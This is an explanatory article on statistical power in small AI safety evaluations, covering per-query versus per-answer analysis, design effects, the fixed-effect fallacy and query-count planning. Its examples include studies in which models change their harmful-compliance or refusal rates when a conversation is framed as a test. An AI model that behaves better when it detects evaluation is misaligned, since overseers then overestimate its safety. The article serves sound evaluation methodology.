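# Statistical power and the choice between per-query and per-observation analysis in small AI safety evaluations

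## Queries, observations and the two sources of chance variation

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves in situations that bear on risk. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts, scenarios or tasks and scores, for instance, whether an answer complies with a harmful request or whether an AI agent switches off the monitoring it works under. The share of answers that show the behaviour is a safety signal, meaning a measured behaviour that bears on risk. Evaluators often compare this signal between two conditions, such as two versions of a model or a prompt, and must judge whether the difference is due to more than chance.

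Language models complicate that judgement because a model can answer the same prompt any number of times. An evaluation therefore has two sample sizes: the number of queries (distinct test items) and the number of observations (scored answers or runs). Ten answers to one query are ten observations, and a result can depend on whether the analyst treats them as ten pieces of evidence or as one.

### Why the evaluations are small

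Much recent work of this kind concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that a conversation is a test. If a model behaves better when tested than in ordinary use, the test overstates its safety. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four models 199 harmful prompts in six languages, with and without a note that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation. The note raised the refusal rate by 13.8 percentage points on average, a large effect in a fairly large study.

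*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) is closer in scale to the evaluations discussed here. It used 20 items, each in two wordings and under three framings (an internal safety evaluation, a live user interaction and a standalone request), with seven answers to every version, for a total of 840 answers per model. Compared with the live framing, the evaluation framing lowered harmful compliance by 3.6 points in OLMo-3-Instruct but raised it by 17.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the contrast between model families disappeared when a second model graded the answers, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but an evaluator cannot assume the direction of such an effect.

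An evaluation may have only twenty items because each one can be difficult to write and grade or slow to run. A query about weapons or cyberattacks needs a specialist to write it and often another to judge the answers, and a single agent run can take hours of computing. Burnat and Davidson plan a full study with 480 items and three human annotators to check that the paired wordings ask for the same thing; in the pilot, a language model did this check. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, used only the 55 prompts from a safety dataset that drew the most remarks about being tested, but collected 500 answers to each. That was too many to grade by hand, so they graded two samples of 40 and 54 answers themselves and used a language model for the rest.

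The count is even smaller when a human expert attacks the model interactively. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Because queries are scarce and answers are usually easy to generate, evaluators sensibly collect many answers to each of a few queries.

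### The running example

The running example is an invented evaluation with 24 queries. The evaluator samples 10 answers to each original query and 10 more with an added cue that the conversation is a test, giving 240 answers in each condition. The harmful behaviour appears in 39 answers without the cue (16.25%) and 57 with it (23.75%), a difference of 7.5 percentage points.

She can also calculate the difference for each query by subtracting the harmful share without the cue from the harmful share with it. Those 24 differences average 0.075, the same 7.5 points. Their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 0.20, well over twice the size of the effect.

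### Which queries, and which answers

If a researcher reran a 24-query evaluation from scratch, the results would differ for two reasons. She would write 24 new queries, and the model might refuse some of them more readily than the old ones. Even if she reused the old queries, the model would give different answers, because the software picks each word partly at random.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same split as an equation. The score on query *i* is

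s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would reach on that query over endlessly many answers, and ε_i is the luck of the particular answer. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the convenient measure here because the two variances simply add: the total variance of a single score is the variance of the x_i between queries plus the average variance of the ε_i within queries.

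Either source of variation can mislead on its own. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested variation between answers by comparing a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. The single answer gave the wrong label for about 7.5% of prompts. Wang illustrates variation between queries with a hypothetical set of 100 true-or-false questions, on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Each model always gives the same answer to a given question, but a different set of 100 questions could easily change either score by five, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

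Turning the model's randomness off, so that it always gives its most probable answer, removes the second source of variation. Garg and colleagues generated their answers this way, one per prompt. Miller advises against lowering the randomness just to reduce noise, because this can move variance from within queries to between them, where extra answers per query cannot reduce it. For example, if scores are yes-or-no and the queries' true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between queries is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. With the randomness off, a query with an average of 0.6 always scores 1 and a query with an average of 0.4 always scores 0. The within-query variance falls to zero, but the between-query variance triples to 1/4, which equals the old total.

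Nobody knows the true variances of a real evaluation; an evaluator estimates them from pilot data or assumes them. For the running example the assumptions are these:

| Source of variation | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between queries | 0.06 | Spread of the queries' true harmful shares, in each condition |
| Within queries | 0.10 | Luck of the single answer, in each condition |
| True per-query effects | 0.02 | Spread of the cue's true effect from query to query |

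These variances fit the data. A yes-or-no score with the example's overall rate of 20% (96 of 480) has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the sum of 0.06 for the query baselines and 0.10 for the answers. The per-query differences should have a variance of 0.02 for the true effects plus 0.10/10 for the answers in each of the two conditions, or 0.04 in total. The square root of 0.04 is 0.20, which matches the observed standard deviation. The 0.06 is not in this total because each query appears in both conditions, so its baseline cancels.

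### Standard error, intra-cluster correlation and design effect

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over hypothetical repetitions of the study. Its square is the between-query variance divided by the number of queries, plus the within-query variance divided by the number of answers. For the harmful share in one condition of the example, this is 0.06/24 + 0.10/240, or about 0.0029, which gives a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. Collecting a million answers to each query would make the second term practically zero but would only reduce the standard error to 5.0 points.

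A 95% confidence interval is a range that an evaluator calculates by a method which captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For large samples it runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Without the cue, that puts the true harmful share between about 6% and 27%. (For 24 queries the proper multiplier is nearer 2.07, which widens the range a little.)

Now suppose the evaluator ignores the queries and treats the 240 answers as independent data points. The squared standard error becomes 0.16/240 and the standard error 2.6 points, less than half the correct figure. The calculation is wrong because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains in its notes on statistics, answers to the same query share its difficulty, its topic and any influence it has on the model, so their scores rise and fall together.

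The intra-cluster correlation measures how similar the scores for the same query are. It is the share of total score variance that lies between queries, here 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.10) = 0.375. It ranges from 0, where two answers to the same query score no more alike than answers to different queries, to 1, where every answer to a query gets the same score and a second answer adds no information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting this number alongside the accuracy of AI agents, and interprets the between-query variance as task difficulty and the within-query variance as the agent's inconsistency.

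From the correlation follows the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean. With K observations per query it is

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

In the example this is 1 + 9 × 0.375 = 4.375. Dividing 240 answers by 4.375 gives an effective sample size of about 55, so the 240 answers estimate the harmful share in one condition, across queries of this kind, about as precisely as 55 answers to 55 separate queries would. The comparison between the two conditions loses far less precision because the baselines cancel.

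A correlation of 0.375 looks low, if anything. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a code benchmark, which would put the design effect for ten answers between 6.3 and 9.6. Coding problems may be a poor guide to refusals, because a model usually either can solve a problem or can't. But harmful answers were also heavily clustered in the pilot by Burnat and Davidson, where one of the 20 items produced 29 of the 48 harmful answers from OLMo-3-Instruct and 12 items produced none. The correlation also depends on which queries are analysed together. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which applies the same ratio to repeated agent runs, warns that mixing tasks with different average scores pushes the correlation above its value on any single task.

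Zhuang and Aranguri's results show how much the unit of analysis can affect the width of an interval. They examined answers whose reasoning text mentions a test of the model's limits. When they pooled all 3,008 such answers, the refusal rate had a margin of ±1.4 points. When they worked from the 52 prompts instead, the 95% interval for the compliance rate ran from 16.9% to 35.0%. Refusal and compliance are opposite ends of the same score here, so the widths can be compared. The interval is under 3 points wide when calculated from answers and about 18 points wide when calculated from prompts.

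Queries can themselves be clustered. Twenty-five paraphrases of one template amount to fewer than 25 independent queries, and Kaur calculates that even a weak correlation of 0.1 among them gives a design effect of 3.4. Miller found that on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error.

### Testing for a difference

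A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. When Burnat and Davidson compared test framing with neutral framing in OLMo-3-Instruct, refusals were 11.8 points higher under the test framing, with a p-value of 0.007. If the framing made no difference, a result at least this extreme would occur about seven times in a thousand. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

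By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05 and null otherwise. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. With a threshold of 0.05, five in every hundred tests of nonexistent effects will produce a false positive, provided that the standard error is right. If the standard error is too small, chance differences reach significance more often, which is why Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) warns that ignoring clusters can lead researchers to detect differences that are not there.

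The opposite error is to miss an effect that exists. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is present, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect that a design can detect with that power is its minimum detectable effect. Safety evaluations can have much less power. Kaur estimates that HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, has 18.7% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

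All of these quantities depend on the unit of analysis, the thing that counts as one independent piece of evidence. In a per-query analysis, the evaluator averages the scores within each query and runs the test on the averages. In a per-observation analysis, every scored answer is its own data point. Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts once, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among them, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users encounter.

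One reasonable analysis of the 24 queries and 480 answers in the running example gives a significant difference, and another gives a null result. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists treating 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants among the standard threats to valid inference, and Miller rejects pooled standard errors for the same reason. But Lin also grants that repeated answers to one prompt, each in a fresh conversation, may be independent draws from what the model would produce on that prompt. Miller's objection depends on his stated assumption that the queries are a random draw from some larger population and that the evaluator wants to learn about that population.

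## Deciding what the result should apply to

Before she picks a test, the evaluator in the running example has to decide which queries her result is about. She can ask whether the cue changes the model's behaviour on the 24 queries in her file, which would support a fixed-set claim, or on harmful requests of this kind, which would support a population claim. For a population claim, the 24 queries stand in for all the others she could have written. Both claims are legitimate, and the same data can support the fixed-set claim without supporting the population claim.

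### How the claim changes the standard error

Random variation in the answers is the only one of the two sources of chance variation that affects a fixed-set claim, because a repeat of the study would reuse the same 24 queries. A repeat that checks a population claim would need 24 new queries, and the cue might affect those more or less strongly.

For the fixed-set claim, the squared standard error of the difference therefore contains only the answer noise from the two conditions:

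0.10/240 + 0.10/240 = 0.00083

That gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. For the population claim, the variance of the cue's true effect from query to query (0.02) adds another term:

0.00083 + 0.02/24 = 0.00167

The standard error for the population claim is 4.1 points. The observed difference is 7.5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 13.2 for the fixed-set claim and −0.9 to 15.9 for the population claim (using the multiplier of 2.07 for 24 queries). So the evaluator has fairly good evidence that the cue raises the harmful share on her own queries, but she cannot rule out that it has no effect on such queries in general.

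Collecting more answers per query mainly makes the estimate for the fixed-set claim more precise. With 100 answers per query in each condition, the standard error for that claim would fall to 0.9 points. The standard error for the population claim would fall only to 3.0 points, and it could not go below 2.9 however many answers were collected per query.

The gap between the two claims comes entirely from that variance of 0.02. If the cue had the same effect on every query, the two standard errors would be equal and any 24 queries would do. Analysts sometimes assume such a constant effect without saying so. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, reports regressions that give each prompt its own baseline, because the same prompts recur across conditions and runs. A regression that lets only the baseline vary by prompt still treats the effect of a condition as the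 same for every prompt. That assumption looks wrong in the running example, because random variation in the answers alone would give the per-query differences a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the observed figure is 0.20.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a formal version of the distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. It analyses results from 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test).

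On GPQA-Diamond, the choice of method hardly changed the estimated accuracies, but it changed the intervals around them a good deal. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary, compares several ways to calculate these intervals. The most familiar divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but one that is much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it treats the spread between questions as noise even though the questions stay the same. Pooling all the answers causes the opposite error, giving an interval that is too narrow when the result is meant to apply to a population of queries.

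NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as in the running example. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy. A mixed model, a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty, narrowed them further but required extra assumptions about the data.

The same regressions split the variance into variance between questions and variance within them, and this split can differ between tasks with the same average score. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which has logical arguments to check. The models answered each Penguins question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one Penguins question to the next. Rerunning the same questions would therefore change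 the Penguins score less than the Formal Fallacies score, and replacing them with new questions would change it more.

Generalized accuracy applies only to items similar to those in the benchmark, which may differ greatly from the queries a model receives in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity measure based on word frequencies, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of the text gave nearly the same figures. Kaur points out that a type of request that is very rare in the test could be very common in deployment, so a test result does not limit the deployment rate unless the evaluator assumes some link between the two.

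The real queries in that comparison came from ordinary use, though, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare these benchmarks with. An evaluator making a claim about a population should at least say which population she means. "Requests of the kind our two specialists write" is a narrower population than "harmful requests", and naming it is usually more honest.

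### The fixed-effect fallacy and pseudoreplication

Psychologists faced this problem decades before language models existed. In 1964 Coleman complained that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point" if their conclusions hold only for the words used in the experiment. Herbert Clark took up the argument in 1973 and called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley retell the thought experiment behind it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024).

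Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, happens to get easy nouns, tests a group of participants and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result would probably hold up with new participants as long as the words stayed the same, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general. Recruiting more participants would only make both experimenters more confident in their wrong conclusions. In an AI evaluation, collecting more answers to the same queries has the same effect.

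The mistake can greatly increase false positives. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the standard tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which would be at least 50% for a test with the usual 5% threshold.

Raaijmakers and colleagues disputed Clark's remedy, which was to treat the words as a random sample in every such analysis (summarised in Schuurman, 2011). They argued that researchers often match the words across conditions or rotate the same words through all of them, which greatly reduces the bias. When researchers do this carefully, they said, the ordinary analysis by participants is enough.

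This objection matters for AI evaluations because many of them use the same queries in both conditions. In the running example, using a different set of 24 queries in each condition would give a standard error of 7.6 points instead of 4.1. But pairing removes only the differences between the queries' baselines, not the differences in how much the cue affects each query, so the objection weakens Clark's argument as it applies to paired designs but does not refute it.

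Ecologists call a close relative of this fallacy pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) illustrates it with bags of maple leaves. A researcher wants to know whether leaves rot at different speeds at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake, and puts eight bags at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the 16 bags is legitimate, but a significant result is evidence only of a difference between those two spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the real units. In an evaluation, queries are much like the locations, and answers are much like the bags.

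Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. By his definition, researchers commit it when they test a hypothesis against the wrong source of variation, so whether a study is at fault depends on its design, analysis and claim together. In his example, 16 bags of leaves split between two spots at different depths in a lake could support a claim about those two spots, but not about the effect of depth. Replying to critics some twenty years later, Hurlbert pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests.

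### The same fallacy with language models

Ball and colleagues tested how well a measured accuracy holds for trivially different versions of a task. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, lists that repeated two words and asked how often the first word occurred. With lists of 20 items made from "mango" and "peach", it was right 48.2% of the time. With "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they used "mango" and "peach" again but put the question after the list, accuracy was 76.2%.

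Each figure comes from 500 newly generated lists, so the usual margin of error around 48.2% is about 4.4 points either way. That margin covers the choice of lists and random variation in the model's answers, but not the choice of words or phrasing, which Ball and colleagues fixed for each condition. Newer models may count much better, but a margin of error is still only a lower bound whenever something the experimenter held fixed also affects the score.

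How much the choice of prompt matters depends on what the evaluator measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They used ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 answers from each model to each version. They then divided the variance of two scores, the originality of the ideas and their number:

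| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt and model in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is what remains after the other three shares.) If we leave out the model's own share and count the combination as variation between prompts, these shares give a rough intra-cluster correlation for a typical single model of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. With ten answers per prompt, the design effect would be 8.4 for originality and 3.8 for the number of ideas, although both scores come from the same answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the correlation for one safety signal applies to another.

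Haase and colleagues also warn of the reverse mistake, in which someone who collects one answer per prompt may take chance variation for an effect of the prompt. Their own figures also have limited scope. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, and four were small edits of the basic prompt. All ten asked about a plastic bottle, so the variance shares may not apply to other objects, let alone to harmful requests.

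### Choosing the level

Scores can cluster at several levels, including the query and the answer. An answer may be scored more than once, several queries may share a template, and all results from one model depend on the same training.

| Level | What repetition at this level averages out | Claim that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | Inconsistency of the grader | This answer is harmful |
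| Answer | Luck of the single answer | The model does this on these queries |
| Query | Choice of queries | The model does this on queries of this kind |
| Template family | Shared wording or format | The model does this however the request is phrased |
| Model | Peculiarities of one trained model | Models of this kind do this |

A workable rule is that the unit of analysis should be at least as coarse as both the level at which the evaluator assigned the condition and the level over which the claim generalises.

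In the running example, the evaluator adds or leaves out the cue separately for each conversation, so she can use single answers as units for a fixed-set claim. For a population claim, the unit is the query. If she had instead added the cue to 12 of the queries and left it out of the other 12, the query would be the smallest unit she could use for either claim, because no number of answers per query could separate the effect of the cue from the differences between the two groups of queries.

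A comparison of training methods can easily end up applying only to the particular models tested. Suppose a company trains one model with a new safety method and another without it, then collects 5,000 answers from each. It can measure the difference between these two models precisely, but it has only one training run for each condition. Two runs of the same method might also have produced different models, so the company needs several runs with the method and several without it to attribute the difference to the method.

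When a claim is about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the model. In the pilot by Burnat and Davidson, test framing lowered harmful compliance in one model and raised it in another, so adding items for either model would not have shown how framing affects models in general. For such a claim, the study by Garg and colleagues has a sample size of four models, even though it used 199 prompts in six languages. A claim about both new models and new queries has to allow for variation in both. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, makes the equivalent point about people and test materials. Averaging over the materials risks conclusions that hold only for those materials, and the same is true of people.

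In adaptive red teaming, where an expert bases each probe on the last reply, the unit of analysis is the whole campaign, as Kaur argues. A second trial means starting from the beginning with a different operator or random seed, and carrying nothing over from the first.

A single trial can still provide strong evidence. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the campaign would fail against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If unsafe models gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to shift the odds as far.

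But the campaign has to distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than the one above. These rates are illustrative. To measure real ones, an evaluator would have to run the campaign against both a model known to have the dangerous capability and an acceptable model. Kaur finds that laboratories often build models with the dangerous capability for reference but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

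### Two published counts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over earlier frontier models. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

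The rate doubled, but this is one query with ten observations per checkpoint. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of 0.37 that chance alone would divide the nine completions at least this unevenly between two sets of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 completions out of 10 to reach significance, because 8 would have given p = 0.07. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, also has a p-value of 0.37.

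All of this concerns a fixed-set claim about a single range. For a claim about network attacks in general, the sample size is one, which is too few to estimate the variation between ranges. AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of frontier capabilities. The first completion of Cooling Tower supports this better than the rise from 3 to 6 does. Still, two ranges are a very small sample, and both simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker already has access to.

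The Claude 2 model card reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five answers sampled for each, so it has many queries and few answers per query. It does not give the rate of harmful answers, but if each flagged prompt drew at least one harmful answer and the others drew none, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. As Kaur points out, the card also notes that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled answers, so a flagged prompt did not always draw a harmful answer.

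On that reading, the count per prompt also depends on how many answers Anthropic sampled. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 41% in five tries and 99.5% in fifty. "Four of 328 prompts" then means four prompts on which the model failed within five tries, and a developer who sampled more answers from the same model would look worse. The average harmful share per query avoids this problem because extra answers make it more precise without raising it.

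### When the single answer is the right unit

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to care about a fixed set of queries. A developer might run the same 24 requests on every new version of a model to catch regressions. A regulator might name certain scenarios that a model must handle safely, or a product might send the model only a few fixed prompts. In these cases there is no wider population to generalize to, and a per-query analysis adds irrelevant uncertainty about other queries. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the problem in psychology, also says that treating the test materials as fixed is not always an error and that some cases are debatable.

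Evaluators rarely draw safety queries at random from a defined population. Specialists write them, or researchers select them for a purpose, as Zhuang and Aranguri did with their 55 prompts. A standard error that treats such queries as a random sample assumes sampling that never happened, so perhaps the evaluator can justify only a claim about that fixed set of queries.

This is a fair criticism of population claims, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to make one anyway. Hand-picked queries can be both biased and few, and the per-query standard error at least accounts for the small number. If she makes the fixed-set claim instead, she has to keep to it even in the abstract and the headline. She can write "the cue raised harmful compliance on our 24 queries", but not "models behave worse when they know they are being tested". She also needs answers from separate, fresh conversations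 and a test that compares answers within each query, because the pooled test ignores which query an answer came from. A fixed set also stops being a useful measure of safety once developers start training models to pass it.

The other good reason to look at single answers is to support a claim that something can happen at all. If a model has once produced working instructions for a weapon, the number of queries hardly matters. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If the testing procedure reports a harmful output by mistake with probability 0.01, one reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. The first completion of Cooling Tower was this kind of evidence, and it would have been nearly as informative if it had been the only success in thirty attempts.

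A single failure proves that a model can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails. On Kaur's figures, one harmful output in 520 prompts favours a harm rate of 0.1% over one of 0.05% by only about 1.5 to 1. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, it favours the lower one by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% should have produced around five harmful outputs. A single failure is even weaker evidence of a condition's effect, since a model that gives one dangerous answer with the test cue present might have given the same answer without it.

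## Planning the number of queries and samples

Once the evaluator knows which queries her claim covers, she can calculate, before collecting any answers, how small an effect her design would detect. She needs rough values for the variances and must decide how small an effect is worth detecting. From here on, she is making a population claim unless the text says otherwise.

### The variance of a paired difference

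When both conditions use the same queries, the analysis needs only one number per query, the average score with the cue minus the average score without it. Call the conditions A and B. The observed difference for query *i* is the true difference, x_A,i − x_B,i, plus whatever luck remains in the two sets of answers. Averaging K answers divides the variance of that luck by K. The model generates the two sets separately, so their variances add, and the variance of one query's observed difference is

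ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-query variances in the two conditions, 0.10 each in the running example. The term ω² is the variance of the true per-query effects, 0.02 in the example. Averaging over n independent queries divides everything by n:

variance of the estimated effect = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

For 24 queries with 10 answers in each condition, the variance is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01)/24 = 0.00167, and its square root is the standard error of 4.1 points from the previous section. Adding queries reduces all three terms, but adding answers per query doesn't change ω².

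### The minimum detectable effect

A result is significant at the 5% level when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true effect is δ. The estimates from repeated studies would scatter around δ, and 80% of them would lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. Power is therefore 80% when that point falls exactly on the significance threshold, which happens when δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Written out, the minimum detectable effect is

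δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

and solving for n gives the number of queries needed to detect an effect of size δ:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

(The value 7.85 comes from squaring 2.80 before it is rounded.) Miller gives both formulas in a general form that allows other significance and power levels, and a different K in each condition.

The running example has a minimum detectable effect of 2.80 × 4.08, or 11.4 points. With so few queries, the evaluator should use the t distribution, which accounts for the standard error being an estimate, and this raises the minimum detectable effect to 12 points. If the cue's true effect is 5 points, the power is only about 23%.

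Changing K while keeping the 24 queries gives the following (all figures use the normal distribution, so the true requirements are slightly higher):

| Answers per query and condition | Minimum detectable effect, 24 queries | Power for a true 5 points, 24 queries | Queries needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 points | 8% | 691 |
| 10 | 11.4 points | 23% | 126 |
| 100 | 8.5 points | 38% | 70 |
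| Unlimited | 8.1 points | 41% | 63 |

Going from 1 answer to 10 is well worth it. Going from 10 to 100 takes 4,320 more answers and lowers the minimum detectable effect by only 3 points, and it can't fall below about 8 points however many answers the evaluator collects. To detect an effect of 5 points with 10 answers each, she needs 126 queries, about five times as many as she has. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many queries, because δ is squared in the formula.

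The formula assumes that the queries are independent. If the 126 queries came from 21 templates with six variants each, and the per-query differences had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2 within templates, the design effect would be 2 and she would need 252 queries. The calculation uses the correlation of the differences, which may be lower than that of the scores.

### More queries or more answers

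Miller recommends increasing K, the number of answers per query, until the remaining answer noise is small compared with the variance between queries. For the harmful share in one condition of the running example, the answer noise is 0.10/K and the variance between queries is 0.06, so a handful of answers is enough. For the difference between conditions, the answer noise is 0.20/K and the variance between queries is 0.02, and the two are equal only at K = 10. Comparing conditions therefore justifies more answers per query than estimating a single rate, because pairing has already removed most of the variance between queries.

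For a fixed-set claim, whose standard error leaves out ω², 27 answers per query in each condition would be enough to detect a 5-point effect on those 24 queries.

If the model gives its verdict in a single word, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to that word instead of sampling. This is equivalent to sampling unlimited answers, and Miller recommends it where possible. It does not work when the model reasons before it answers, or when the behaviour consists of a long text or a series of actions, as in many safety evaluations.

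If she can still write new queries, the best K depends on what queries and answers cost. Let c_q be the cost of writing and checking one query and c_s the cost of generating and grading one answer. With the same within-query variance σ² in both conditions, the variance of the estimate is (ω² + 2σ²/K)/n and the total cost is n × (c_q + 2K × c_s). Multiplying the two cancels n, so the best K is the one that makes the product smallest. Only two terms of the product change with K. One is 2Kω²c_s, which grows with K, and the other is 2σ²c_q/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

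K = √((σ² / ω²) × (c_q / c_s))

In the example, σ²/ω² is 5. Suppose a query costs $100 because a specialist writes it, and an answer costs $5 because it is a long agent run. The cost ratio is 20, so the best K is √(20 × 5) = 10. Detecting a 5-point effect then takes 126 queries at $200 each, or $25,200. With one answer per query in each condition, it would take 691 queries and cost about $76,000. With 100 answers, it would take only 70 queries but cost $77,000.

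The number of answers per query (K) doesn't need to be exactly optimal. Using 5 or 20 answers instead of 10 raises the cost by only about 13%. But the best K is higher when answers are cheap relative to queries. If a query costs $50 and an answer costs 10 cents, the best K is 50.

### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A pilot study can supply all three variances if it has at least two answers per query in each condition. The evaluator first estimates σ_A² and σ_B² by calculating the variance among the answers to each query in that condition, dividing by K − 1 rather than K, and averaging the results over the queries. For example, with yes-or-no scores, a query with 3 harmful answers out of 10 has a within-query variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 10/9, or 0.23.

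The estimate of ω² is the variance of the observed per-query differences minus the answer noise they still contain. In the running example, that is 0.04 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.02. Wang tested the effect of omitting this subtraction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per question, and the variance estimate was off by about 70%. Simulating a set of 2,000 questions did not help, because the bias is present in every question. In the running example, omitting the subtraction would double the estimate of ω² to 0.04 and raise the required number of queries from 126 to 189.

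Even a correctly calculated estimate from a small pilot is imprecise. If the per-query differences are approximately normal, 24 queries give a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.079 for their variance, so detecting a 5-point difference could take from 76 to 248 queries. In Wang's tests of the method, typical errors were below 25% with 100 questions and below 13% with 400, and the variance of the true effects was the hardest component to estimate. An evaluator with a small pilot should plan for a variance towards the upper end of the interval.

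A small pilot can also produce an estimate of ω² that is zero or negative. Taking this estimate literally would be a mistake, because the best design under the cost formula would then be a single query with unlimited answers.

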